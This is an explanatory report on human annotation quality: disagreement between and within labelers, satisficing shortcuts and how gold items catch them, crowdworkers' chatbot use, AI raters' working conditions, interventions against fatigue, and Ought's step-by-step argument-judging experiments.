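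Having people judge the same items twice can show how much of the disagreement between them comes from lasting differences in their views. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, two people labeled the same item differently 33.3% of the time, and one person labeled it differently on two occasions 25.8% of the time. If all 16 people had held identical views but been just as inconsistent, they would still have disagreed about 26% of the time, so lasting differences of opinion account for only seven or eight of the 33 percentage points. These differences accounted for the least disagreement, about four points, when people judged whether a phrase referred to anything, and the most, 14 points, when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. They accounted for only about six points for offensive language, where many people would expect opinions to differ most.

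It is much harder to tell from an item's text whether people will answer it inconsistently. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two researchers with training in computational linguistics to classify the items that had produced conflicting answers as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two researchers' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks. Even after they resolved their disagreements by discussion, the categories didn't predict how often annotators agreed with one another or with themselves.

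## What shortcuts do workers take, and can they be caught?

Workers can save effort by giving acceptable-looking answers without doing all the thinking the task requires. Employers can usually catch people who have stopped reading, but someone who skimps only on the hard items is difficult to tell from an honest worker. Some workers now also use chatbots, with estimates ranging from 1% of submissions on one marketplace to 84% of participants in a small survey on another.

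### Settling for good enough

The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the standard account of these shortcuts in 1991, in his research on surveys. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) divides careful answering into four steps. People work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgment, and choose the option that fits best. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps less thoroughly and give the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgment, and choose an answer that looks easy to defend or pick one at random.

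Suppose a product review reads "Great, another charger that died in a week." A careful annotator notices the sarcasm and marks the review negative. A weak satisficer might stop at "Great" and mark it positive, while a strong satisficer might mark every review neutral.

Krosnick named three causes of satisficing: the difficulty of the task and the person's ability and motivation. Distractions and the pace of the questions affect difficulty, and practice at thinking about the topic affects ability. Motivation depends partly on fatigue and on whether people believe their answers will be useful. Someone in a factored cognition project who sees only "What is 7 × 4?" has little reason to believe their answer will be useful.

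The theory doesn't predict whether answers will get worse over a long run, because practice improves ability while fatigue reduces motivation. That may be one reason studies of single sessions and studies spanning months have found different results.

Employers are responsible for some of the shortcuts. *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) points out that an annotator's apparent lack of motivation may come from negligence, low pay or, more often, both. The paper discusses SQuAD, a dataset for which workers wrote five questions about each Wikipedia paragraph. Workers were told to use their own words, but the paragraphs had similar structures and workers had no incentive to vary their approach, so many copied the pattern of the text.

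### Six ways to save effort

Most shortcuts leave traces in the data, but honest work can leave the same traces.

| Shortcut | Example | Honest work that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one label | Marking 60 tweets in a row "not hateful" without reading them | Labeling a batch with hardly any hateful tweets |
| Answering too fast | Rating a long answer after ten seconds | Recognising a familiar item at once |
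| Using stock phrases | Writing the same vague sentence under every photograph, as a few Visual Genome workers did | Describing many similar photographs |
| Choosing the default | Leaving a slider in the middle | Being undecided |
| Skipping the hard part | Rating a chatbot's answer on its style without checking its facts | Already knowing the facts |
| Passing the item to a language model | Pasting the question into ChatGPT and copying the reply | Writing an answer in another program and pasting it in |

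The design of a form can encourage shortcuts. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, compared the five versions of the tweet task that Beck and colleagues also studied. When the questions about offensive language and hate speech shared a screen, annotators called 51.6% of tweets offensive and 26.8% hateful. In the four versions with separate screens, they called 54.4% to 59.0% offensive and 28.2% to 33.5% hateful. Annotators could tick both boxes on the shared screen, but they may have ticked only one, or "neither", because it was quicker. Other explanations are possible, and the smallest gap for hate speech was only 1.4 percentage points.

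Survey respondents sometimes knowingly give wrong answers to shorten a survey. Kern and colleagues cite several studies in which people did this, for example by answering no when a yes would lead to more questions.

### How much haste pays

Suppose a job pays 5 cents an item. A careful worker who spends 20 seconds on each item completes 180 an hour and earns $9, while a hasty worker who spends 5 seconds completes 720 and earns $36.

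Refusing to pay for bad work reduces this advantage but may not remove it. If every page contains one gold item, the employer pays nothing for a page when the worker gets that item wrong, and the hasty worker misses 20% of the gold items, the $36 falls to $28.80. The hasty worker would have to miss 75% of them before the shortcut paid no better than careful work. Even a worker who picked one of three labels at random would miss only 67% and earn $12 an hour.

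Dismissal is a stronger deterrent because the worker also loses future income. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but a tired worker can still save effort by thinking less about each item. A quota brings back the pressure to hurry, because slow workers may lose their jobs.

The threshold experiment by Hata and colleagues showed that many people work carefully even when they could get away with less. But *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which asked people to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor annotations. It still had to pay everyone, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100.

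### What gold items catch

Suppose 5% of items are gold and a shortcut gets 20% of them wrong. Each item then has a 1% chance of being a gold item that the worker misses:

chance of no misses in 100 items = (1 − 0.05 × 0.20)^100 = 0.99^100 ≈ 37%

More than a third of workers who take this shortcut would still have a perfect record after 100 items. After 720 items, which a hurried worker gets through in an hour, fewer than 0.1% would.

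However, an employer can't dismiss people for one miss, because careful workers also make mistakes. Suppose careful workers miss 5% of gold items, and the employer removes anyone who misses at least three of the 20 gold items in a 400-item job. This rule catches 79% of the people taking the shortcut but also removes about 8% of the careful workers. If 10 workers in 100 take the shortcut, the employer will remove about eight of those 10 and about seven of the 90 careful workers.

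Gold items are even worse at catching shortcuts that fail only on hard items. Suppose 80 of every 100 items are easy, and careful workers get 99% of the easy items and 85% of the hard ones right, while skimmers get 99% and 50%. Skimmers then make almost 11 errors per 100 items, and careful workers make about four. If all the gold items are easy, both groups will get 99% of them right.

Employers have good reason to choose easy gold items, because the correct answer has to be beyond dispute. If they used items that divide experts, they would punish workers for reasonable answers. They can add hard items on which experts agree, but they need a lot of them. If the gold items have the same mix of difficulty as the rest of the job, only one item in 100 will be both hard and gold, and a worker will have to label about 2,000 items to see 20 of them.

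### Fast workers and long runs

Many employers also look for answers that come too quickly, but practice makes honest people faster. A rule that flags anyone who takes less than half as long as they did in training would have flagged the Setswana students by the sixth batch, even though rushing doesn't explain why their agreement fell.

A check for long runs of the same label has a similar problem. If 10% of tweets are hateful and they come in random order, a perfect annotator will produce about six runs of 20 or more "not hateful" labels in a batch of 500. If half the tweets are hateful, a run that long will occur in only about one batch in 2,000. The cutoff for a suspicious run therefore has to depend on how common each label is, which the employer may not know in advance.

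A safer approach is to compare the labels that different workers gave the same items. If one worker marks 20 tweets in a row "not hateful" and three others mark five of those tweets hateful, the employer has reason to look more closely. Speed and run length are useful for choosing whose work to recheck, but they are weak grounds for refusing to pay.

### Asking a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of chatbot use. In June 2023, the researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a small language model to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those that workers had written for an earlier study. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written. Counting only those classed as machine-written with at least 98% confidence reduced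 the number to 15 (33%).

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The detector classed all five as human, which is encouraging, but five is a very small sample. Heavy chatbot use is also likely on this kind of task, because summarising an abstract is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

The same team then ran the task on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at academic researchers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates that workers used a language model for about a third of 168 summaries. In a follow-up with 720 workers, the estimated rate was 27.6% without any restrictions and about 16% when the researchers directly asked people not to use a chatbot and made copying harder. Asking workers whether they had used one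 was unreliable. Of the 31 people whose behaviour clearly showed chatbot use, only 11 admitted it.

More recent estimates differ widely between marketplaces. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Mechanical Turk has since closed, and its rate is probably a poor guide to other marketplaces.

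The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), found much less AI use. Rather than infer it from people's writing, the researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them by time to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over the three years.

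About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases, or more than 200 each. A project that hired one of these 21 could have a serious problem even though the average is low.

The 1% figure could be too low, because three quarters of the workers regularly used other chatbots, which the researchers couldn't see, and workers who cheated heavily may have been less willing to share their records. It could also be too high, because everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly and so probably relied on it more than other workers did. The submissions came from all sorts of studies, including many where a chatbot would be little help, while Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that suited one.

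There is little evidence that long runs lead people to use chatbots. Xu and Malkin tried a ten-minute version of their survey on Prolific and flagged one person in 50, compared with four in 50 for the five-minute version. Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot use in longer tasks, possibly because those tasks involve more writing, but no link with how many submissions a worker made per day. Neither study followed people through hundreds of similar items.

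### Can employers detect it?

Many researchers rely on their own impressions to spot answers written by language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 100 of them had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 people. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

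Speed may be a poor sign that a worker is taking shortcuts, since copying, waiting and pasting all take time. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with just over six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Odd questions with no single expected wording worked better. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected chatbot users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 people. These questions will probably stop working once workers learn about them or chatbots change their style.

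Gold items should be useless against someone who passes every question to a chatbot, since a chatbot can answer most of them correctly. But the suspected chatbot users probably used one only for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. On a multiple-choice comprehension question that every chatbot Xu and Malkin tested got right, 67% of the suspected users answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others.

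Blocking copy and paste can make answers worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Another 14% or so may have tampered with the page, since their keystroke records were missing.

Workers who use a chatbot run little risk of losing their pay. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues detected ChatGPT use, almost exactly the rate for other submissions. In 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI, the researchers paid every time. Prolific offers a tool that looks for AI in written answers, but it doesn't check choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which make up most labeling work. About half of the assisted submissions involved answers of this kind.

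### When agreement rises for the wrong reason

Workers who paste the same question into the same chatbot will usually get similar answers. Veselovsky and colleagues scored how much summaries resembled one another, and the machine-written ones averaged 45.6%, while the human ones averaged 27.1%. The written answers in Xu and Malkin's survey showed the same pattern.

Chatbot use is hard to spot from agreement scores because it can raise them. Suppose three people compare pairs of chatbot replies, and any two of them agree on 70% of the pairs. If all three start asking the same model which reply is better, and it gives any two of them the same answer 95% of the time, their agreement rises to 95%. Each person's self-agreement probably rises too. A project that removed its least consistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues tried in their analysis, would tend to keep the people who rely on a chatbot.

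Ordinary carelessness can also make answers look more consistent. Someone who ticks "agree" all the way down a page gives the same answer to every question meant to measure the same thing. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* describes an experiment on this effect with university students and paid respondents.

Machine-written answers may be good. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, machine-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords from the abstracts, compared with 31% for human-written ones. Models have improved a great deal since 2023. A buyer who only wants accurate summaries may be satisfied with machine-written ones, but would pay less by using the model directly.

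A chatbot's answers are useless to a buyer who wants to know what people think. Sehgal and colleagues found that in 55% of the assisted submissions, workers used ChatGPT for something personal or subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. If an AI company pays people to say which of two replies they prefer and they ask a chatbot, the company is training its model on the chatbot's choices instead of theirs.

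### Deadlines for people who rate AI

Some of the best-documented pressure to take shortcuts comes from the AI industry. The contractor GlobalLogic hires people to rate the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* reports that Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, had to complete dozens of tasks a day in about ten minutes each, and developed anxiety and panic attacks.

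*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the article, includes another rater's account. About six months after she started, her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, and sometimes more. If an answer that long contains ten factual claims and each takes 90 seconds to look up, checking them all takes the full 15 minutes and leaves no time to read or rate, so a rater who wants to finish on time has to skip some checks.

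Bloomberg reported in 2023 that people rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had time limits as short as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Google told the Guardian that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Hurried ratings could still mislead the company about how good its products are. GlobalLogic declined to comment when The Nation (2025) asked about its raters' demands for better pay and job security.

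A survey of 160 US data workers, run by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity between April and July 2025, suggests that these complaints are common. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Median pay was $15 an hour. Time pressure, poor training and low pay correspond closely to Krosnick's three causes. But the organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and they didn't measure rating quality.

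Instructions can also stop workers from skipping hard items, which is an honest alternative to guessing. In December 2024, Android Authority reported that GlobalLogic's raters, who had previously been able to skip prompts outside their expertise, now had to rate the parts they understood. Google defended the change by saying it wanted feedback on many aspects of an answer. A rater who knows no medicine can judge whether a medical answer is clear, but may also be tempted to guess whether it is correct.

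Job insecurity can lead people to work long sessions even without a tight deadline. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI to do their old jobs, follows a writer called Katya. She worked for Mercor, which sells training data and required her to install monitoring software. Her first project stopped without warning after two days. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Katya accepted because she was afraid this work would vanish too, and she kept going until she had to sleep.

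## What slows or prevents the decline?

Breaks and bonuses can keep annotators working longer, and ordering tasks sensibly can help them work faster, but experiments have rarely found that any of these improves accuracy. Researchers have had more success predicting when a worker is likely to be wrong and letting a model answer instead, although they have tested this mainly on simulated workers.

### Games and comics between tasks

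Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested very short breaks on Mechanical Turk. They hired 270 workers for three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, judging whether to merge database entries, and answering quick yes-or-no questions about pictures. Everyone had at least an hour of work available and could stop at any time. A third got no breaks, another third sometimes got a game in which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds, and the rest sometimes got a comic.

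The main measure was how many tasks people did before they left. If the published regression uses the usual logarithmic scale, it implies these averages:

| Task | No breaks | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5.4 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| Merging database entries | 12.7 | 16.9 | 35.8 |
| Identifying pictures | 47.6 | 22.1 | 71.1 |

The comic's effect on the picture task and the game's effect on the merging task were not statistically significant. The game drove people away from the picture task, perhaps because it only distracted them from quick, easy work.

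Accuracy on gold items was slightly higher with breaks, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. If the standard deviation of accuracy between workers was ten percentage points, only a difference of about five points or more would have been significant. People who got breaks also tended to stay longer, so their averages included more late answers. If late answers are worse, breaks could have helped each person without raising the group's average.

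According to a reader's published notes (*Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*), Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues offered workers a dice game or the next part of a story about every ten minutes in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (2015). Both diversions kept about 20% more people on a Wikipedia task. The story worked about as well on a task that involved merging database entries, but the game made no difference. On a picture task, fewer people stayed at first and more stayed later. Accuracy didn't change.

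Keeping labelers longer can make the data worse. If someone would have quit from tiredness after 200 items, but a comic keeps them working until 400, the employer gets another 200 answers from a tired person.

A longer rest might help more than a brief diversion such as a comic. Rzeszotarski and colleagues cite a 1989 study of data entry to support the rule that a break's benefit is roughly proportional to its length. The street-scene annotators at Quality Match also seemed to recover during pauses, but those pauses were not randomly assigned.

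Crowdworkers also take their own breaks by switching to something else. *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing* (2016) found signs that people performed worse when they switched more often. A message encouraging workers to stay focused, shown only after the system detected multitasking, reduced switching.

### Does variety help?

People lose time when they switch between different kinds of work, which is a drawback of mixing tasks to relieve boredom. According to Cai, Iqbal and Teevan's *Chain Reactions* (2016), Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues found in *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (2015) that inserting extra microtasks and delays can hurt workers' performance.

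Cai, Iqbal and Teevan ran three experiments in which 557 people edited sentences in chains of up to three tasks. Some tasks were easy, such as finding a word that appeared twice in a row, and others were hard, such as paraphrasing a sentence for a five-year-old. People found the repeated word in 14.9 seconds if they had just done the same task on two other sentences, and in 18.5 seconds if they had done two different easy tasks on the same sentence. Paraphrasing felt less demanding when people stayed with one sentence. They started typing a paraphrase after 16 seconds if they had first done two moderately difficult tasks on that sentence, compared with 47 seconds if they had done no tasks first.

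None of the three experiments found a difference in quality. The typical chain took just over two minutes, so the results are weak evidence about how well someone judges after hundreds of items. They still suggest that a factored cognition project could save effort by giving one person several subquestions about the same material. That person would then see more of the whole problem, which Ought tried to prevent in its design.

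Allen and Gadiraju (2025), in *Making the Switch*, varied how people entered their answers. Their 717 workers rated film reviews or classified birds' beaks in three batches of ten, using a mouse and keyboard for some batches and hand gestures for others. The order of the methods affected how long people took, but not their accuracy. They also cite an earlier study by Aipe and Gadiraju in which workers were more accurate when successive tasks were similar, even though they found the work boring. If that result holds over longer runs, an employer who varies the tasks to relieve boredom may get less accurate answers.

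The order of questions can also change how varied a job feels. In *Paintings, Not Noise*, Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024) asked 176 crowdworkers four yes-or-no questions about each of 44 car ads, such as whether the ad showed joy. One group answered one question for all 44 ads before starting the next question. A second group answered all four questions about one ad before moving to the next ad, and a third got every combination of ad and question in random order.

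All three groups were about 85% accurate, to within a percentage point. The random group gave 12.5 correct answers a minute, compared with 14.4 for the group that finished one picture at a time. Surprisingly, people found the random order less varied than answering one question for all 44 pictures before moving to the next. They also found it somewhat more boring, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Knaeble and colleagues suggest that constant random changes blur together, while a new question after 44 pictures feels like a real change.

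Random order still helps cancel sequence effects and measure decline. A project can keep the questions about each picture together and still get most of both benefits by shuffling the pictures separately for each worker.

### Telling people what the work is for

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. They thanked one group and told its members that they were helping researchers identify tumor cells. A second group had to mark "objects of interest" and got no explanation. A third group got no explanation either, and learned that the researchers would throw its work away.

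Knowing the purpose made people more willing to work. Of those who knew it, 80.6% labeled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those who got no explanation and 72.3% of those whose work would be discarded. People who knew the purpose were also about 23% more likely to label five or more images. Labeling five images took about 25 minutes and paid 40 cents in total, with the rate falling for each image.

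The explanation had no significant effect on quality. Workers found 91% of the cells on average, but those who knew their work would be discarded found about 7% fewer. They didn't label fewer images, so they seem to have taken less care with each one.

Believing that an answer is useless seems to do more harm than not knowing its use, which is mildly reassuring for factored cognition, where people may never learn what their answers are for. But the experiment compared groups over fairly short sessions, so it doesn't show whether a sense of purpose slows a decline over hundreds of items.

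### Bonuses for staying

Difallah, Catasta and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling-Up the Crowd*, tested whether the timing of payments affects how long people stay. With a bonus budget of 50 cents for 50 tasks, their schemes would work roughly like this:

- **Fixed:** one cent for every task.
- **Falling:** about two cents for the first task, shrinking to almost nothing by the last.
- **Rising:** almost nothing at first, growing to about two cents.
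- **Milestone:** nothing for most tasks, but a lump sum at regular intervals, such as ten cents after every tenth task.
- **Random:** a lottery with many small prizes and a few large ones.

Workers matched product names, classified butterflies or searched the web for customer-service telephone numbers. Bonuses for reaching milestones kept them working longest. Bonuses that shrank over time worked well on tasks that were tedious until workers had learned them, because the extra money came when the work was hardest.

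The study mainly measured how many tasks people completed. At the average speeds, a batch took only about 12 to 26 minutes. A milestone bonus could hurt quality, since a tired worker who has done 45 tasks has a strong reason to hurry through five more to earn it. A rising bonus has a similar problem because it pays most when people are most tired.

*Task Sequence Design* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that in a sequence of three tasks, the prices of all the earlier tasks influenced the quality of work on the current one. Whether the previous task had been easier or harder made little difference.

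### Predicting the next mistake

Instead of trying to keep people alert, an employer can try to predict when they will be wrong. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, illustrate the idea with two invented workers who have each answered ten questions. A 1 is a right answer and a 0 is a wrong one:

- Alice: 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
- Bob: 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1

Both are 50% accurate, but Bob looks more likely to get the next question right. The model captures this with a hidden number, x, that stands for a worker's current form:

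x now = c + φ × (x before) + noise

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Good and bad spells last when φ is close to 1, while a worker with φ close to −1 alternates between doing well and doing badly. With c = 0.1, φ = 0.9 and a starting value of −1, Bob's chance of being right is 31% on the first question, 35% on the second and 39% on the third, and it approaches 73% over time. (The paper prints a value of −0.5 for Bob's first step, but its formula gives −0.8.) With φ changed to −0.9, Alice's chances on the first three questions are 73%, 31% and 69%.

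In both cases x moves towards a fixed long-run level, so the model is a better fit for workers who lapse and recover than for workers who keep getting worse all day.

Jung and colleagues tested the model on the records of 63 crowdworkers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. It started with data on whether each worker's first ten answers were right, then predicted whether the rest would be right, one at a time. Its predictions were correct 65% of the time. Skipping predictions close to 50–50 raised accuracy to as much as 82% but left fewer predictions.

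They also used the predictions to produce new labels. The workers' original labels matched the experts' 59% of the time, and the new ones 79%. A simpler method, based on each worker's overall accuracy so far, reached 71%. Part of both gains probably came from leaving out doubtful cases.

The bigger problem is that the model required data on whether each earlier answer was right. An employer usually has this data only for gold items, which are often too far apart to reveal a short lapse before it ends.

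### Choosing between a person and a model

Mou and colleagues use similar predictions to decide whether a person or the model should answer each question. The system should ask the person only if they are at least as likely to be right as the model. For example, if the model has a 90% chance of being right about a photograph, the system should ask a worker who is currently 95% accurate, but use the model's answer if the worker's accuracy has dropped to 80%.

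The system can't observe these chances directly, so it learns to estimate which choice is better:

1. A photograph arrives, and a neural network turns it into numbers that describe it.
2. A second network, which carries a memory from one photograph to the next, combines these numbers with the result of the person's last checked answer.
3. The system scores every possible label, and also scores the option of asking the person.
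4. If asking the person scores at least as high as the best label, the person answers. Otherwise the model gives the best label.
5. If the person answered and someone checks the answer, the system uses the result for the next photograph. Otherwise it keeps the last result it had.

The experts in the main tests were simulated. For the photographs, Mou and colleagues copied the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H workers whose performance had changed sharply. A simulated expert's chance of being right depended only on a photograph's position in the sequence, regardless of how hard the photograph was. The system was 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% accurate with the three experts, or 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points better than a standard system that ignored changes over time.

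Mou and colleagues also replayed the three workers' real answers, 200 from each. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be due to chance. But they had trained the system on accuracy curves drawn from these same answers, so it had already learned when each worker's accuracy would drop.

Most of the improvement came from this advance knowledge. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. That information was more useful when an expert changed unexpectedly. It added 0.58 points for one expert during a temporary 15-point drop in accuracy. An employer has no accuracy curve for a new worker, so it would have to rely much more on the worker's recent answers.

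The method also helps only when accuracy changes by a fairly large amount. In a second test, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who tired over the working day, based on the trainee reports described earlier. Realistic changes in accuracy were too small to affect which X-rays should go to the radiologist, so they exaggerated them. The system then scored 0.836, compared with 0.792 for the standard system, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a third test, on hate speech with three invented patterns of change, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

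When a worker's accuracy declines only slightly, switching items from the worker to a model improves accuracy very little. If the worker's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, the model becomes the better choice only for items on which its chance of being right is between 92% and 95%. If a tenth of the items are in that range, switching them to the model improves overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

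The system also gets no new data on a worker it has stopped asking, so it may not detect that a rested worker has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally asking such a worker a question to check. They also propose keeping a separate record for each of several experts and sending each item to whoever is most reliable at the time. That version would be more useful for preference ratings, where a model's answer can't replace a person's.

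### How many items should one person do?

Employers can also limit how many items each person labels, but if the limit is too low, workers reach it just as they have learned the job. Suppose workers get 80% of their first 20 items right while they learn, and 95% of the next 80. Their accuracy would then drop by one percentage point with every 20 items, to 94%, then 93%, and so on.

| Items per worker | Average accuracy |
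|---|---|
| 20 | 80.0% |
| 40 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 92.0% |
| 140 | 92.4% |
| 200 | 92.0% |
| 300 | 90.3% |

The best length is 140 items, because the next 20 would be only 92% accurate, which is below the average so far. In general, a worker should stop when their next answers are likely to be less accurate than their average so far.

Any length from 100 to 200 items is almost as good as the best one. Stopping too early is worse than going on too long in this example, since 40 items per worker gives lower average accuracy than 300. If a thousand people answered one question each, all of them would still be learning, and only 80% of the answers would be right.

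Discarding the first 20 answers as practice would help more than finding the best run length. A worker who answered 100 questions would then provide 80 usable answers at 95% accuracy. Each usable answer would cost 25% more, because the employer would still pay for the practice.

Bringing the same people back avoids most of that loss. If workers remember what they learned and recover fully overnight, they could do 100 items a day and be 95% accurate from the second day on, which would average 94.7% over ten days. Under these assumptions, the best arrangement is a small group of returning workers who do short sessions.

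The curve that Liao and colleagues fitted to the street-scene annotators gives a rough idea of a good session length for real workers. If each ten-minute break returns people to the start of the curve, sessions of about 2.4 hours would minimize average disagreement, with the odds of disagreeing averaging about 30% below their starting level. The average odds would be about 13% below that level with half-hour sessions, because people would spend too much of their time warming up, and about 15% below it with four-hour sessions. The upturn at the end of the curve is uncertain, so the evidence against four-hour sessions is weaker than the evidence against half-hour ones.

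## What happened when people were given the pieces of a larger problem?

Splitting a problem among people has worked well on simple, orderly tasks and poorly on most others. People made fewer mistakes when software broke a sum into steps. But volunteers who programmed in ten-minute turns solved only four of 40 problems, and people who judged arguments one step at a time disagreed widely. Nobody measured whether the participants got worse over a long run, and most of the failures seem to have had other causes.

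### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought tested factored cognition on film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020). Ought wanted to know whether a group could tell true claims about a review from false ones if each person saw only a small part of the evidence.

1. An expert, who in practice was a member of Ought's staff, read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false.
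2. The same expert built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotes from the review, even if the claim was false.
3. Another expert added quotes that counted against it.
4. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was that the claim in that step was true.

Ought made three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judges decided whether the quotes supported a subclaim, while others assumed the subclaims were true and decided whether they supported the main claim. A depth-2 argument had 4.2 steps on average.

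The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged every step. At depth 0, the median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so judges couldn't guess the answers from the claims alone.

An argument passed only if every step passed. Ought passed a step if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates was above a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at a threshold of 50%. The results at depth 2 depended heavily on the choice of percentile and threshold. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that Ought accepted.

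| A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1st percentile is above 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| The 1st percentile is above 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| The 25th percentile is above 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The median is above 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Ought chose the settings in the top row after seeing the data, to get as much recall as possible with precision above 80%. Eleven claims passed, and ten of them were true. If passing had nothing to do with truth, settings fixed in advance would do that well only about once in 570 tries. But Ought searched through thousands of settings, which made it more likely that at least one would do that well by chance. At depth 0, where the judges had no evidence, the same search found settings with 100% precision, although only two claims passed.

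The strict settings also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The 1st percentile of a handful of estimates is almost the same as the lowest estimate, so a single very doubtful judge could cause an argument to be rejected. A depth-2 argument received about 32 judgments. If each had just under a 3% chance of being very low, more than half of the true claims would be rejected.

It isn't clear that the extra layer helped. The best settings at depth 1 gave 82% precision and 36% recall, and Ought doesn't consider the difference from depth 2 established. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims, compared with 200 characters of supporting quotes for depth-1 judges.

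### Why the judges made mistakes

Judges gave widely different answers to the same step. On most steps, their average estimate of how likely the claim was to be true was above 50%, even when it was false. They may have agreed with the claims to save effort, but they were also reading quotes that someone had picked to persuade them, so careful judges might have leaned towards "true" as well.

To study the mistakes, Ought used the settings in the third row of the table. It lists nine false claims that passed, although a precision of 60% implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight, the individual steps were too complicated. Most arguments had more than one problem.

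One false claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". It was supported by quotes in which the reviewer called the film's characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the clues were scattered over a review perhaps 5,000 characters long. The opposing expert could quote only 200 characters of it and couldn't add any explanation.

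Another claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Each subclaim sounded relevant, and judges didn't notice that none of them connected the excitement to the politics.

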